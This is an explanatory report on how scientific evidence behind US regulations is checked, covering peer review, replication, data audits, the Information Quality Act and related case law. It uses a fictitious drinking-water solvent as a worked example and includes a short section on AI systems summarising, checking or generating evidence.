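# Independent validation of the scientific evidence used in regulation, and how it applies to AI

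## What does it mean to validate evidence before a regulation relies on it?

Governments use scientific evidence to decide how much of a chemical may remain in drinking water, which pesticides farmers may spray and which medicines doctors may prescribe. The evidence comes from universities, companies with a product to sell and the regulators themselves. Independent validation is a check of that evidence, or of the method that produced it, by people who did not produce it and have no stake in the result. Various laws and standards call for some form of it, including, in the United States, the Information Quality Act, which concerns the quality of information that federal agencies publish, and many of the statutes under which agencies write rules.

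"Validation" covers several different activities, and a study can pass one without passing the others. For example, experts can approve a paper without seeing its data, and a second team can repeat a flawed calculation exactly and get the same wrong number.

### From a rat study to a legal limit

Suppose an industrial solvent is found in the groundwater of several states, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to decide how much may remain in tap water. The solvent, studies and numbers in this example are fictitious, but the procedure is real.

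A toxicologist gives groups of rats different daily doses of a solvent and sees liver damage at the higher doses, but none at 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight. Epidemiologists, who study disease in populations, compare towns whose wells are contaminated with the solvent to towns with clean wells. Much can go wrong even at this stage. A technician may mix the dose badly or enter it in the wrong column, and someone may make up the data. There may be too few rats for a rare effect to appear. People in the contaminated towns may drink more alcohol, so that harm caused by alcohol is attributed to the solvent.

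The next step is a literature review. Reviewers search databases for every relevant study, discard the irrelevant ones, copy the numbers out of the rest and often combine them statistically in a meta-analysis. They can miss a study or wrongly discard one, and they often make mistakes when copying the numbers. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* reports that one team rechecked two trials from each of 27 meta-analyses and found errors in the data for at least one of the two trials in 63% of the meta-analyses.

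Such slips can change a review's numbers without changing its overall conclusion. Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, had independent researchers repeat ten reviews of health treatments. In about half of the repeated database searches, the number of records found differed from the original by more than 10%. Eight of the ten combined results differed from the published ones by more than 10%, either in the estimate or in the width of its uncertainty range. Five still did after the team had dealt with the discrepancies, including its own mistakes. Only one result changed direction or statistical significance, and that change disappeared after the corrections. This is fairly reassuring, although the team could use only reviews that had reported their methods unusually fully. A drinking-water limit also depends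 on the size of an estimate as well as its direction, so a difference too small to change a doctor's decision could still change the limit.

Then the agency calculates. For a chemical that harms health without causing cancer, EPA takes a dose from the key study and divides it by uncertainty factors. Say the agency allows a factor of 10 because people may be more sensitive than rats, and another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. The result is the reference dose, the amount that a person could take in daily for a lifetime without expected harm. EPA multiplies it by body weight, divides by daily water consumption, and then scales it down to leave room for exposure through food and air. For a person of 70 kilograms who drinks 2 litres a day and gets a fifth of their exposure from water, the sum is:

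1 mg/kg ÷ 100 × 70 kg ÷ 2 litres × 0.2 = 0.07 mg per litre, or 70 micrograms per litre

Every step is a multiplication or a division, so an error in the starting number changes the final answer by the same factor. If the laboratory misplaced a decimal point and the harmless dose was really 0.1 milligrams, the answer should have been 7 micrograms, and the later arithmetic would not reveal the mistake.

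EPA must also estimate how much illness a limit would prevent, because the law requires an analysis of benefits and costs. For that it needs a risk model, here an equation fitted to the rat or population data that predicts how much disease a given dose causes. Tap water contains far less solvent than the rats received, so the equation has to predict disease at doses well below any that anyone has tested. Two equations can fit the rat data equally well and give very different predictions at those low doses.

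The 70 micrograms is only a non-binding health goal. EPA sets the enforceable limit as close to the goal as is feasible, taking cost into account. If the best affordable treatment leaves 100 micrograms in the water, the limit may be 100. At this last stage, an engineer may overestimate how well a filter works, a drafter may copy a figure from an outdated version of the analysis, or officials may write with more confidence than the studies justify. The U.S. Code's *National drinking water regulations* partly address this overconfidence by requiring EPA to set out each significant uncertainty in its health estimates and to identify the peer-reviewed studies it knows of that support those estimates and those that fail to support them.

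The agency makes the rule in public, through a procedure called notice and comment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, the agency publishes a proposed rule, typically gives the public at least 30 days to comment, reviews the comments and then publishes the final rule with its responses. The rulemaking record consists of the documents, data and comments that the agency had before it. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended in 2013 that the record hold everything the agency "considered", meaning roughly whatever a person with substantive responsibility for the rule had reviewed to judge its possible significance, including studies that the reviewer disagreed with. If a water company sues over the solvent limit, the court judges the rule on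 this record. Public comment can expose errors, but no expert has to take part, and commenters can check only the published paper if that is all they have.

### Five kinds of check

The drinking-water statute requires EPA to use "the best available, peer-reviewed science". In peer review, qualified experts who took no part in the work assess it, usually for a journal before publication. They can notice a missing control group, an unsuitable statistical test or a conclusion that goes beyond the results, but they also miss many errors. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, one journal inserted nine major errors into reports of medical trials and gave them to 607 reviewers, who found 2.6 of the errors on average.

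Reviewers usually don't see the raw data either. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) examined 68 clinical trials that the journal *Anaesthesia* had sent out for review, and 78% of the manuscripts didn't state whether the patient-level data were available. Even reviewers who have the materials may not use them. *Reproducibility and replicability in research* surveyed 452 professors, including an engineer who was unwilling to run submitted code for lack of time.

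Reproducibility means getting the same result by applying the same methods to the same data. For the solvent, a second statistician would rerun the analysis using the toxicologist's spreadsheet and code. This reveals arithmetic slips, faulty code and choices that the toxicologist forgot to mention. It cannot reveal false data, because the second analysis uses the same data. Nguyen, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions*, tried to rerun 121 meta-analyses and fully reproduced 86% of them, with no difference large enough to alter the interpretation of any result. But they did not check the numbers in the reviews against the original studies, so they would have missed the copying errors described above.

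Researchers often cannot try to reproduce a published result because the data are unavailable. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports on SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers tested published work in the social and behavioural sciences. Data were available for only 24% of a sample of 600 papers. Of the 143 papers that the researchers could test, 74% reproduced at least approximately. The rate was 91% where the authors had shared both data and code, and 38% where the researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

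Replication means getting a consistent result from a new study with new data. For example, if a study reports that a chemical damaged rats' livers, another laboratory can give the same chemical to new rats. If the original result was a fluke or fabricated, the damage will probably not reappear. SCORE researchers tried to replicate findings from 164 social science papers and succeeded with 49%. The effects in the new studies were on average less than half as large as in the originals. The replication rate in toxicology may be higher or lower.

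A failed replication is also hard to interpret. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) explains that the cause may be error or fraud, but may equally be an unknown source of real variation, such as a difference between two strains of rat. A successful replication doesn't rule out error, because two laboratories that use the same flawed method can get the same wrong result. Replication is also slow and expensive, and sometimes it would be unethical. For example, researchers can't contaminate a second town's wells to check the harm observed in the first. The National Academies committee considered a heavy focus on replicating single studies inefficient, and thought that reviewing the accumulated evidence was often a better way to gain confidence in a finding.

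An audit of raw data examines the original measurements, such as the laboratory notebooks, the record for each animal or the row for each patient. A withdrawn paper on pesticides shows why such an audit can be useful. In June 1996 the journal *Science* published a paper from Tulane University which, according to The World's *Chemical study withdrawn* (2013), reported that two pesticides together could be hundreds of times as toxic as either alone. The paper had passed peer review, and according to The Independent's *Flawed research had the world on the run* (1997) it made headlines across the United States and in Europe. A year later the senior author, John McLachlan, withdrew it because he could not replicate the results. The failed replication showed that something was wrong but did not identify the cause. Federal investigators eventually concluded that a former member of the team had intentionally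 falsified the results. An opinion column, Fox News' *EPA program based on false information*, quotes their finding that there was "no original data or other corroborating evidence" to support the paper as a whole.

Auditors who can see individual patient data find problems that other readers miss. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials as an editor of that journal. Carlisle judged that 44% of the 153 trials with a spreadsheet of individual patients contained false data, compared with 2% of the 373 without one. One trial had gone through five revisions and into print before the journal asked for its spreadsheet. Carlisle then sorted its 536 rows by age, height and weight and found blocks of copied data. The 44% can't be taken as a rate for medicine in general, because it is one person's judgement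 and the journal at first requested data only from trials that already looked suspicious, and later routinely from seven countries that submitted many manuscripts. Still, the gap between 44% and 2% is hard to explain by selection alone, given how little an editor can check in a summary table. Audits can also miss problems, since a careful forger can avoid obvious patterns and honest data can come from a badly designed experiment. Merely asking for the data does some good, though. In Bramley's sample, the request led researchers to report errors in their own manuscripts for 9% of the trials.

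Validating a method or model means testing the tool itself, separately from the findings of any study that used it. To validate a test for the solvent, chemists add known amounts to clean water and check whether the instrument returns the right figures, ideally in several laboratories. To validate a risk model, analysts compare its predictions with observations that its builders did not use. The drinking-water statute touches on this by requiring data from accepted methods, or from the best available methods if their reliability and the nature of the decision justify using the data. A sound tool can still give a wrong answer if someone feeds it bad data or applies it to a case unlike those in the test, such as using a model that works for adults to predict risks to infants.

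Passing one check is a poor guide to passing another. SCORE researchers found that their measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related. An agency that wanted full assurance about the solvent would therefore need several checks, and each would take time, during which people would keep drinking the water. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Contaminants Under the Safe Drinking Water Act (SDWA)* reports that some members of Congress find the regulatory process too slow, while others object to speeding it up by dropping requirements such as the use of peer-reviewed science.

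### Independent of whom, and of what?

Independence from the author is the most familiar kind and the easiest to arrange. The people who repeated the ten reviews for Hamilton and colleagues had not worked on those reviews or on the studies in them, and they saw the published results only after submitting their own.

Someone who checks evidence may have no connection to its author but still depend on whoever paid for the work. The journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* has retracted a review that influenced regulators for decades and found that the weedkiller glyphosate posed no health risk to humans. The retraction notice, as quoted in *Decades-Old Glyphosate “Safety” Study Pulled After Evidence Of Data Cherry-Picking* on the advocacy site Where the Food Comes From, cites potential conflicts of interest and misrepresentation of what the authors and the study's sponsor had each contributed.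 Regulators who thought the review was an outside assessment may have been reading something closer to the sponsor's own, though the retraction doesn't prove that glyphosate is dangerous.

The agency has interests as well. EPA might pay for the rat study, write the literature review, and then choose the experts who judge both. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal rulemaking, noted in its *Proposed bulletin on peer review and information quality* that agencies often develop or fund the science behind their rules and then oversee its peer review, which can create at least the appearance of a conflict of interest. OMB later issued government-wide standards in its *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005).

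Independence of method and data gets less attention, perhaps because it has nothing to do with anyone's motives. If three teams with no ties to industry or government analyse the same rat data in the same way, their agreement adds very little to what one team could have shown. Changing only the method can make a difference. SCORE gave the original data from 100 papers to at least five analysts per paper and let them choose their own approach. Only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a narrow margin, though 74% supported the same conclusion. The 74% matters more for a rule that depends on a yes-or-no answer, but the 34% is more worrying for the solvent, where the number itself becomes law.

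### Where AI enters the chain

An AI system can summarise evidence, vet it or generate it.

AI can summarise evidence during the literature review. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in answer to a prompt, can search for solvent studies, sort them, copy out the doses and draft the result. In *An Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Umbrella Review of Eating Disorder Meta-Analyses (2020–2025)*, human reviewers checked a sample of the data that an AI had extracted and found 92.8% of 1,075 entries correct. That may be a respectable score, since people make copying errors too, but about one entry in fourteen was wrong, and a single wrong dose is enough to make the solvent calculation wrong. A summary can also mislead when its numbers are correct. Carlisle classed 26% of the trials with spreadsheets as fatally flawed, through either lying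 or incompetence. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that the same 26% "contained fabricated data", which is a stronger charge. Omissions are even harder to notice. If the software discards a study before any official has looked at it, the study may never enter the rulemaking record.

An AI that vets evidence does the job of the peer reviewer, the second statistician or the auditor. It might rerun the toxicologist's code or look for copied rows in the spreadsheet. SCORE included three automated systems for predicting which findings would replicate. None was consistently effective, while the best human forecasts were right more than three-quarters of the time. The programme began in 2019, so this is weak evidence about current models. Fabricated data that look statistically plausible are a more lasting problem, because they may contain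 no anomaly for software to flag. Independence also matters. If an agency used the same LLM to write and check the review of the solvent studies, the checker would have no financial stake but would share many of the author's blind spots.

As a generator, the AI produces the evidence. A model might predict the solvent's toxicity from its chemical structure, and EPA might use that prediction in place of the rat study at the start of the calculation. Auditors would then have no animals or notebook to check, and running the model again would show only that it was stable. Confidence in the prediction would depend mostly on validation of the model, above all on how well it had predicted the toxicity of similar chemicals that its developers had kept out of its training data.

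## What do data-quality laws require of US agencies?

The general US law on the quality of government information, known as the Information Quality Act, is a short provision in a spending act that Congress passed in December 2000. It required OMB to issue guidelines on the "quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity" of the information that agencies give the public. Each agency then had to write its own guidelines, set up a way for affected people to have faulty information corrected, and report the complaints it received to OMB. Because the law contains no scientific standard, Congress left OMB to decide what EPA would have to do before publishing a risk assessment for a chemical such as the solvent in the drinking-water example.

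### The 2002 guidelines

The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity* (2002) define quality as utility, objectivity and integrity. Utility means usefulness to the information's users, including the public. Integrity means security against tampering and unauthorised access, not the honesty of the scientists. Most disputes concern objectivity. Information is objective if the agency presents it accurately, clearly, completely and without bias, names its sources where it can, and has used sound statistical and research methods.

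The guidelines apply only to information that an agency "disseminates". They don't cover the solvent study when a university toxicologist publishes it in a journal, even if EPA paid for the work, as long as the toxicologist decided what to publish. They cover it once EPA relies on it to support a proposed limit. The definition excludes press releases, rulings on individual cases and several other kinds of document, and courts have since decided lawsuits on the basis of these exclusions.

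A stricter test applies to influential information, meaning information an agency can reasonably expect to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. A risk assessment behind a national drinking-water limit would almost certainly qualify. The agency must be open enough about its data and methods that the result is "capable of being substantially reproduced", meaning that a qualified outsider's reanalysis should give a similar result, within an acceptable margin. The margin is smaller for information with greater effects, but OMB gave no figures, so EPA would have to judge whether 75 micrograms is close enough to 70.

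The guidelines would not require EPA to have anyone rerun the calculation. OMB wanted agencies to disclose enough for others to do so, and it thought the main benefit would be letting the public see how much a result depended on the agency's choices. It also rejected a suggestion to require outside confirmation of influential results, because an agency's analysis of a major rule is often the only one.

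The test is looser for original data, such as the measurements from each rat. Agencies consult scientists and then choose which kinds of data the test can practically cover. OMB pointed out that nobody could repeat the radiation exposures from the Chernobyl accident, and that repeating a clinical trial of a failed treatment might be unethical.

A study can become influential years after publication. OMB gave the example of five peer-reviewed studies that seem unimportant when agencies release them, but that one agency later uses as the basis for a far-reaching rule. Before proposing the rule, that agency must check whether outsiders could reproduce each study's results. If a study fails this check, the agency may still use it, but only if it is open about the methods and discloses any robustness checks that the guidelines require.

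When privacy, trade secrets or intellectual property justify withholding data from the public, OMB requires the agency to run especially rigorous robustness checks in place of public access, and to document them. For example, the agency can test whether a key statistic changes under a different method of analysis. It must always disclose its data sources, methods and assumptions. For the solvent, EPA could fit a second equation to the rat data and see how much the predicted risk changed at low doses. This would be informative, but EPA would be checking its own work, and a second equation is unlikely to expose false entries in a spreadsheet that no outsider can see.

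An agency may generally presume that data and results are objective if independent outside experts have formally reviewed them, and anyone who disagrees has to make a persuasive case against them. Review by a scientific journal counts. OMB nevertheless doubted that journal review was always enough. It cited the falsified pesticide paper from *Science* described above, without naming the university or the scientist, and concluded that information with important effects needs checks beyond peer review. The doubt seems justified, given how few planted errors reviewers find. But it is hard to reconcile with the presumption, which puts the burden of proof on a challenger who may never have seen the data.

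### Peer review before publication

OMB acted on its doubts in the Peer Review Bulletin of December 2004. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review*, the controversial first draft drew nearly 200 comments, and some observers feared a centralised system inside OMB, open to political manipulation or control by regulated companies. The revised version gave agencies substantial discretion to decide which information was influential and so needed review. It also extended the requirement beyond information used in regulation. The final text from the Office of Management and Budget (2005) applies to information that agencies release on or after 16 June 2005.

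An agency must arrange peer review of all its influential scientific information. The Office of Management and Budget (2021) explains in a report to Congress that the agency can consult experts individually or convene a panel, and should consider how novel and complex the science is, how much the decision depends on it, what reviews it has already had and what another would cost. The agency also keeps a list of forthcoming documents on its website so that outsiders can send data and comments to the reviewers.

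The Bulletin sets stricter rules for "highly influential scientific assessments". A scientific assessment, such as a meta-analysis or risk assessment, evaluates a body of evidence. It is highly influential if its effect on the public or private sector could exceed $500 million in a single year, if it is novel, controversial or precedent-setting, or if other agencies have a significant interest in it. The solvent assessment could therefore come under the stricter rules even if the limit cost water companies very little.

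Reviewers of any influential information must not have taken part in producing it. Agencies screen outside reviewers for conflicts of interest by adopting or adapting the National Academy of Sciences' policy for its own committees, which covers investments, employers, grants and consulting income. For a highly influential assessment, the agency must also exclude its own scientists as reviewers except in rare cases, avoid using the same reviewers repeatedly, and respond in writing to their report. Even so, the agency usually picks the reviewers or hires the contractor who does, writes their questions and decides what to do about their answers. These rules reduce but do not remove the conflict of interest that OMB identified in agencies overseeing the review of their own science.

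The Bulletin does not require peer review for urgent health and safety decisions, national security matters, individual permits and adjudications, routine statistics, financial information, or routine rules on grants and benefits. Agencies can also use an alternative process, such as commissioning a study from the National Academies.

Agencies conduct few reviews under the Bulletin. OMB counted 184 at six agencies in fiscal year 2017 and 176 at eight agencies in fiscal year 2018. Only 12 in each year concerned highly influential assessments. The Department of the Interior reported about 80 a year, while EPA reported six in the first year and seven in the second. Several agencies believe they produce nothing that the Bulletin covers. Some are surely right, since they mostly manage grants or publish routine statistics, but each agency makes that judgement about itself.

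### What the 2019 memorandum added

*Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (Vought, 2019), usually called memorandum M-19-15, tightened several of these rules. Vought issued it as acting director of OMB, and it gave agencies 90 days to update their own guidelines.

Many agencies had copied OMB's general definition of "influential". Vought wanted each agency to list the specific types of influential information it produces, so that staff would know early which documents needed stricter checks. The memorandum also defines information as influential if the agency would find it difficult to reach the same decision without it. This test is clearer than the original definition, but it may exempt a good deal of evidence from the stricter checks. If EPA had ten population studies of the solvent and any nine would support the same limit, it could argue that no single study was influential,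 even though the ten together clearly were.

Other changes concern peer review. Agencies should ask reviewers to judge the objectivity of the underlying data and how much the conclusions depend on the analysts' assumptions. If an influential document changes significantly after its review, the agency should have it reviewed again. A complex model behind an economically significant rule needs peer review before the agency sends the draft to OMB. The Bulletin's requirements also apply when an agency supports a policy with data or models from outside government.

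The memorandum goes further than the 2002 guidelines by saying that agencies should publish computer code if law and policy allow. For results from statistical models or machine learning, agencies must disclose at least the methods, algorithms, parameters and assumptions. Vought also encouraged "tiered access" to confidential data, which lets anyone download a version without the sensitive details and lets approved researchers study a fuller version under controlled conditions. A second statistician could then check the analysis of the towns in the solvent study without EPA publishing anyone's medical records.

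### How a request for correction works

Suppose EPA has published its solvent assessment, and a chemical company believes someone typed the harmless dose as 0.1 milligrams instead of 1. The error would make the resulting limit ten times too strict.

The company first identifies the statement and explains how it violates EPA's or OMB's guidelines. It can challenge facts, data errors or the misuse of a statistical technique, but it cannot use the procedure to argue about policy. It files the request with EPA, not with OMB or a court, and EPA must post the request, its reply and any appeal on its website. If the assessment has passed an independent peer review, the company must also overcome the presumption that the assessment is objective.

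Agencies usually forward a request for correction to the office that released the information, so the people who made the mistake may be the first to consider it. That office drafts a reply, which should answer each technical point, mention any peer review that considered it, and leave out the merits of the policy. EPA shares the draft with OMB before sending it. Vought found that agencies often extended their own deadlines and took a year or more, and the memorandum set a maximum of 120 days unless the requester agrees to wait longer.

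EPA can then correct all, some or none of the disputed information, because the guidelines require only as much correction as the agency considers appropriate. A typing error with no consequences might need only a published note. A tenfold error in the harmless dose would require a new calculation, and perhaps a second peer review.

If EPA refuses, the company can appeal within EPA, so the agency is still judging its own work. The 2002 guidelines called for an objective appeal that did not leave the decision to the office that published the information. Vought later specified that nobody who worked on the first reply should handle the appeal, and that the people who do should be senior enough to overrule their colleagues. Some agencies use a panel of senior managers.

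The procedure helps the company less if EPA is already taking public comments on a proposed limit. *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (2023), the Office of Management and Budget's answers to agencies' questions about the memorandum, lets an agency answer with a short letter when a request repeats an earlier comment. In many cases the agency may also delay its reply until it has dealt with all the comments on the rule. When it replies, it can explain how the original work met the standard of objectivity, and can rely on peer review to show this. It doesn't have to prove that its assessment was right. The company would have a good chance of getting a typing error corrected, but a much smaller chance of overturning a choice between two defensible readings of the rat study.

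### How many requests are there, and how many succeed?

People rarely use the procedure. OMB recorded 48 requests in fiscal year 2003, the first full year, but considered only about 35 of them substantive (Congressional Research Service, 2004). It recorded 37 the next year, and the annual total has since ranged from 12 to 35. Agencies across the federal government received 360 requests in the 16 years to fiscal year 2018, an average of 22.5 a year.

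Most requests for correction fail. *Information Quality Act* (2015), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, covers 87 requests from fiscal years 2010 to 2014. Agencies did not make the requested correction in 59 of them, so at most about a third succeeded. In 15 of those 59 cases, however, the agency dealt with the complaint through another procedure.

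The results for the next two years look better, though requests that take longer seem to do worse. Agencies received 25 requests in fiscal years 2017 and 2018. By the end of the year in which each request arrived, they had made a full correction in response to ten, refused five, moved two to another procedure and left eight pending. Of the ten older requests still open at the end of fiscal year 2016, two had led to a partial correction a year later and none to a full one. EPA received five of the 25 new requests and had made no corrections in response by the end of the year in which they arrived. Perhaps requests to EPA more often challenge its reading of a body of research, while requests to other agencies more often point out plain mistakes, but the totals don't show this.

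These are the latest government-wide totals in the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) reports to Congress. OMB explained in its *Report to Congress on the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulations* (2025) that it would now publish the figures on its website instead. Some agencies report no requests. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Quality* page lists none from 2003 to 2022, and the National Archives' *Information Quality Correction Requests* page lists none for fiscal years 2021 to 2025.

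The records of these requests have been unreliable. GAO found that eight agencies had posted one number of requests on their websites and reported another to OMB. The agencies said this was mostly because of delays in posting. The Department of Defense had not explained online how to file a request, and the Department of Energy's page for filing one was under construction. A low count may therefore partly reflect how hard the procedure was to find.

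### Why have courts mostly refused to enforce the Act?

The leading case began in 2003, when the Salt Institute, a trade association, and the US Chamber of Commerce complained to the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a federal research agency. The agency had published findings, from studies it had helped fund, that eating less salt would lower blood pressure in everyone. The petitioners believed the effect depended on factors such as age, race and a history of high blood pressure, and they asked for the raw data to check this. The agency treated this as an ordinary request for government records and refused it, both initially and on appeal.

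In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (Luttig 2006), a unanimous panel of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held that the petitioners could not sue. A person must have suffered an injury to bring a case in federal court. The violation of a statutory right can count as an injury, but the Information Quality Act creates no right to information or to its correctness. It orders OMB to write guidelines and specifies what they should contain. The court therefore found no injury and did not consider whether the agency's statements about salt were correct.

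Later plaintiffs lost on narrower grounds. In *Americans for Safe Access v. HHS* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that it could not review the health department's decision to deal with a petition through another pending procedure, because that decision was not a final action. In *Prime Time v. Vilsack* (2010), the District of Columbia Circuit accepted OMB's exclusion of documents that agencies prepare when they rule on individual cases. In *Harkonen v. USDOJ* (2015), a doctor wanted the Justice Department to correct a press release about him, but the Ninth Circuit held that the department could leave press releases out of its guidelines.

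The law is not quite settled. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness, a group that supports the Act, points out that the judges in *Harkonen* expressly declined to decide whether the Act ever lets a private person ask a court to review the correctness of government information. The Fourth Circuit's ruling binds only the federal courts in its region. Still, a company would be unwise to count on courts elsewhere ruling differently.

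If EPA turns the assessment into a drinking-water limit, the chemical company can still sue over the limit and argue that EPA based it on a wrong number. An assessment that never leads to a federal rule is harder to challenge, but it can also harm the company. State agencies may act on it, and customers may stop buying the solvent.

### Is the Act a tool for delay?

Critics have long seen the Act as a weapon for industry. The Oil & Gas Journal's *More data quality* reported that environmental and public interest groups saw it as a back-door way to avoid environmental rules, because it made the science behind tougher standards easy to challenge. The Center for Progressive Reform, in *Wishful Thinking on the Right*, welcomed the salt ruling as a setback for those who hoped to block federal action by attacking the information behind it. Supporters reply that regulation improves when agencies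 must ensure their information is trustworthy.

The record gives the critics only limited support. The guidelines don't require an agency to stop work on a rule while a request is pending, and some 22 requests a year can hardly delay thousands of regulations. Most of the documented delay came from agencies that took a year or more to reply to requests. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, complains in its *CEI Letter to OMB* (2020) that two agencies failed to comply with the 2019 memorandum when they handled its requests. The letter asks OMB for rules on enforcement, which suggests that petitioners can do little when an agency ignores the memorandum.

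Some harm could be missing from these totals, however. A single technical request can take a lot of staff time, and GAO's *Information Quality Act* (2006) found that the Act had increased the workload of some agency staff. Officials may also drop a sound but contestable statement to avoid a challenge, which a count of requests would not include. It is also unclear how far industry dominates, because GAO's 2015 review attributed 50 of the 87 requests to a single category of trade associations and advocacy organisations, which can include environmental groups. Businesses filed another 13 and private citizens filed 16.

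The supporters' case isn't strong either, because a procedure that handles about two dozen complaints a year and rejects most of them can't do much to keep all federal information accurate. If the Act has improved federal science, it has probably done so through the peer reviews and published methods that the guidelines require beforehand, so the number of correction requests is a poor measure of that benefit.

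### Quality tests for water and chemicals

Congress has also written data-quality requirements into statutes on particular subjects. The older example is the Safe Drinking Water Act, which has required peer-reviewed science and accepted methods since 1996. In the document it publishes to support a limit, EPA must identify each population that its risk estimates cover, give a central estimate of the risk with suitable upper and lower bounds, and explain how it reconciled inconsistent studies. For the solvent, EPA would have to estimate how much liver disease the chemical might cause, in whom and with what uncertainty.

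In 2002, OMB extended these principles to every agency that publishes analyses of risks to health, safety or the environment. Agencies could adopt them as written or adapt them, and the option to adapt leaves agencies considerable discretion.

Section 26(h) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which Congress added in 2016, covers EPA's decisions about industrial chemicals, including whether to require testing and whether to restrict a chemical's use. When such a decision depends on science, EPA must use information and methods in a manner consistent with the best available science. It must also consider, as applicable:

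- whether the methods are reasonable for the intended use of the information
- how relevant the information is to the decision
- how clearly and completely the documentation covers the data, assumptions, methods and quality checks
- how well the analysts have evaluated variability and uncertainty
- the extent of "independent verification or peer review" of the information or methods

The last item comes closer than the Information Quality Act to requiring independent validation, and it distinguishes verification from peer review, which other provisions tend to merge. A second laboratory that repeats the solvent test provides verification, while experts who read the report provide peer review. However, the word "or" lets EPA count either, and EPA only has to consider the extent of such checks. It can still use a study that nobody has verified or reviewed to support a decision if it explains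 why it trusts the study. The drinking-water statute is stricter because it requires peer-reviewed science, but it doesn't mention verification, so it doesn't automatically rule out a study that passed journal review but whose result a second laboratory could not reproduce.

Both statutes are easier to enforce in court than the Information Quality Act because they govern the decision itself. Someone who challenges a drinking-water limit or a chemical restriction can argue that EPA broke the statute. This argument has succeeded at least once, in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2000), where the District of Columbia Circuit struck down a health goal of zero for chloroform in drinking water. EPA had set the goal at zero even though it had concluded from the best available evidence that chloroform was likely to cause cancer only above a certain dose.

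### What would H.R. 6329 change?

The *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025* (H.R. 6329), a bill now before Congress, would extend the general information-quality guidelines, which cover what agencies publish, to the information they use. For influential information, agencies would have to rely on the best reasonably available evidence that is fit for its purpose when they write rules or guidance. OMB would have a year to update its guidelines, and agencies would have another year to update theirs.

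The larger change is that OMB would have to direct agencies to put the "critical factual material" behind each rule in the rule's public docket, the online file of documents on it, and to cite the other sources that informed the rule. If an agency takes comments on a rule, it would have to let the public comment on that material too. If the material changed after the comment period opened, in a way that might affect the rule, the agency would have to add the new version promptly. In the solvent case, the company could find the mistyped dose while EPA could still change the limit.

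The bill exempts information that the law protects, including private data and copyrighted work, and lets agencies consider the cost of disclosure. An agency that withholds material would have to explain why and describe any steps it is taking to widen access. When someone else owns the rights to a study, the agency could name the owner in the docket and explain how to request a copy.

The bill would not require anyone to check the evidence independently. It doesn't mention lawsuits and authorises no new money. Like the 2000 Act, it works largely by telling OMB to issue guidance for agencies, so a court would probably reject a suit brought directly under it, for the reasons given in the salt case. A fuller docket could still help people who sue over an agency's rule, because they could show the court exactly what the agency relied on.

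The Lobby's bill tracker, *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025*, records that the House passed the bill by 362 votes to 1 on 24 February 2026. In the House Oversight Committee's *House Passes Oversight Committee Legislation to Improve Information Access*, chairman James Comer called the vote an important step towards holding agencies accountable for the information behind their rules, and urged the Senate to pass the bill too. A statute would be harder to undo than Executive Order 14303, the 2025 order on scientific standards, which any president can revoke.

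The Senate received H.R. 6329 and referred it to its Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. As of June 2026, Congress Docket's *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025* listed no action after 25 February. An earlier version, H.R. 7219, reached the House floor in the previous Congress but never became law. H.R. 6329 will also lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

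## Must a study's data be public before a rule can rely on it?

A US agency can usually base a rule on a published study without releasing the study's raw data or even seeing them. Regulated companies have objected to this since the 1990s, and members of Congress have tried several times to change it. Most of the argument goes back to one study of air pollution.

### The Six Cities study

In the mid-1970s, researchers at Harvard University began recruiting adults in six US communities. They asked each person about smoking, education, medical history and exposure to dust and fumes at work, measured local air pollution, and tracked who died. Douglas Dockery and colleagues followed 8,111 people for 14 to 16 years and published the main result in 1993 in *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities*. After adjustment for smoking and other personal risks, the death rate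 in the most polluted city was 1.26 times the rate in the least polluted.

The adjustment matters because people in Steubenville, the Ohio steel town with the dirtiest air, might have smoked more than people in Portage, Wisconsin, which had the cleanest air. Monforton (2012) points out that a comparison based on pollution alone gave a 31% higher risk in Steubenville. Adjusting for smoking, education, weight and other factors removed only a small part of the difference.

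However, six cities provide only six levels of pollution. If Steubenville differed from Portage in some harmful way that the questionnaires missed, recruiting more people in the same two places would not reveal it. A second study, published in 1995, helped with this problem. *Particulate air pollution as a predictor of mortality* combined pollution measurements with the records of about half a million adults whom the American Cancer Society was already following. Death rates were again higher where the air was dirtier, with a ratio of 1.17 between the most and least polluted areas. The paper ruled out smoking as the explanation, but not every other difference between cities.

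Both studies influenced EPA's July 1997 decision to set the first US limits on fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come from vehicle engines, power plants and wood fires. EPA set the annual limit at 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air.

### Why Harvard refused to release the data

When Dockery went to Congress to testify in 1997, people in white lab coats held signs that read "Harvard, release the data!" According to the Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds*, they worked for Citizens for a Sound Economy, an industry-backed group, and handed out fliers accusing Harvard of hiding "secret" data. Dockery had come to explain that Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality and could not share their records.

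The protesters had a reasonable complaint, whatever their motives. Federal money had paid for the study and a national rule now relied on it, but the companies that would have to pay to comply could read only the published paper. Peer review did little to address this complaint, since journal reviewers seldom see raw data.

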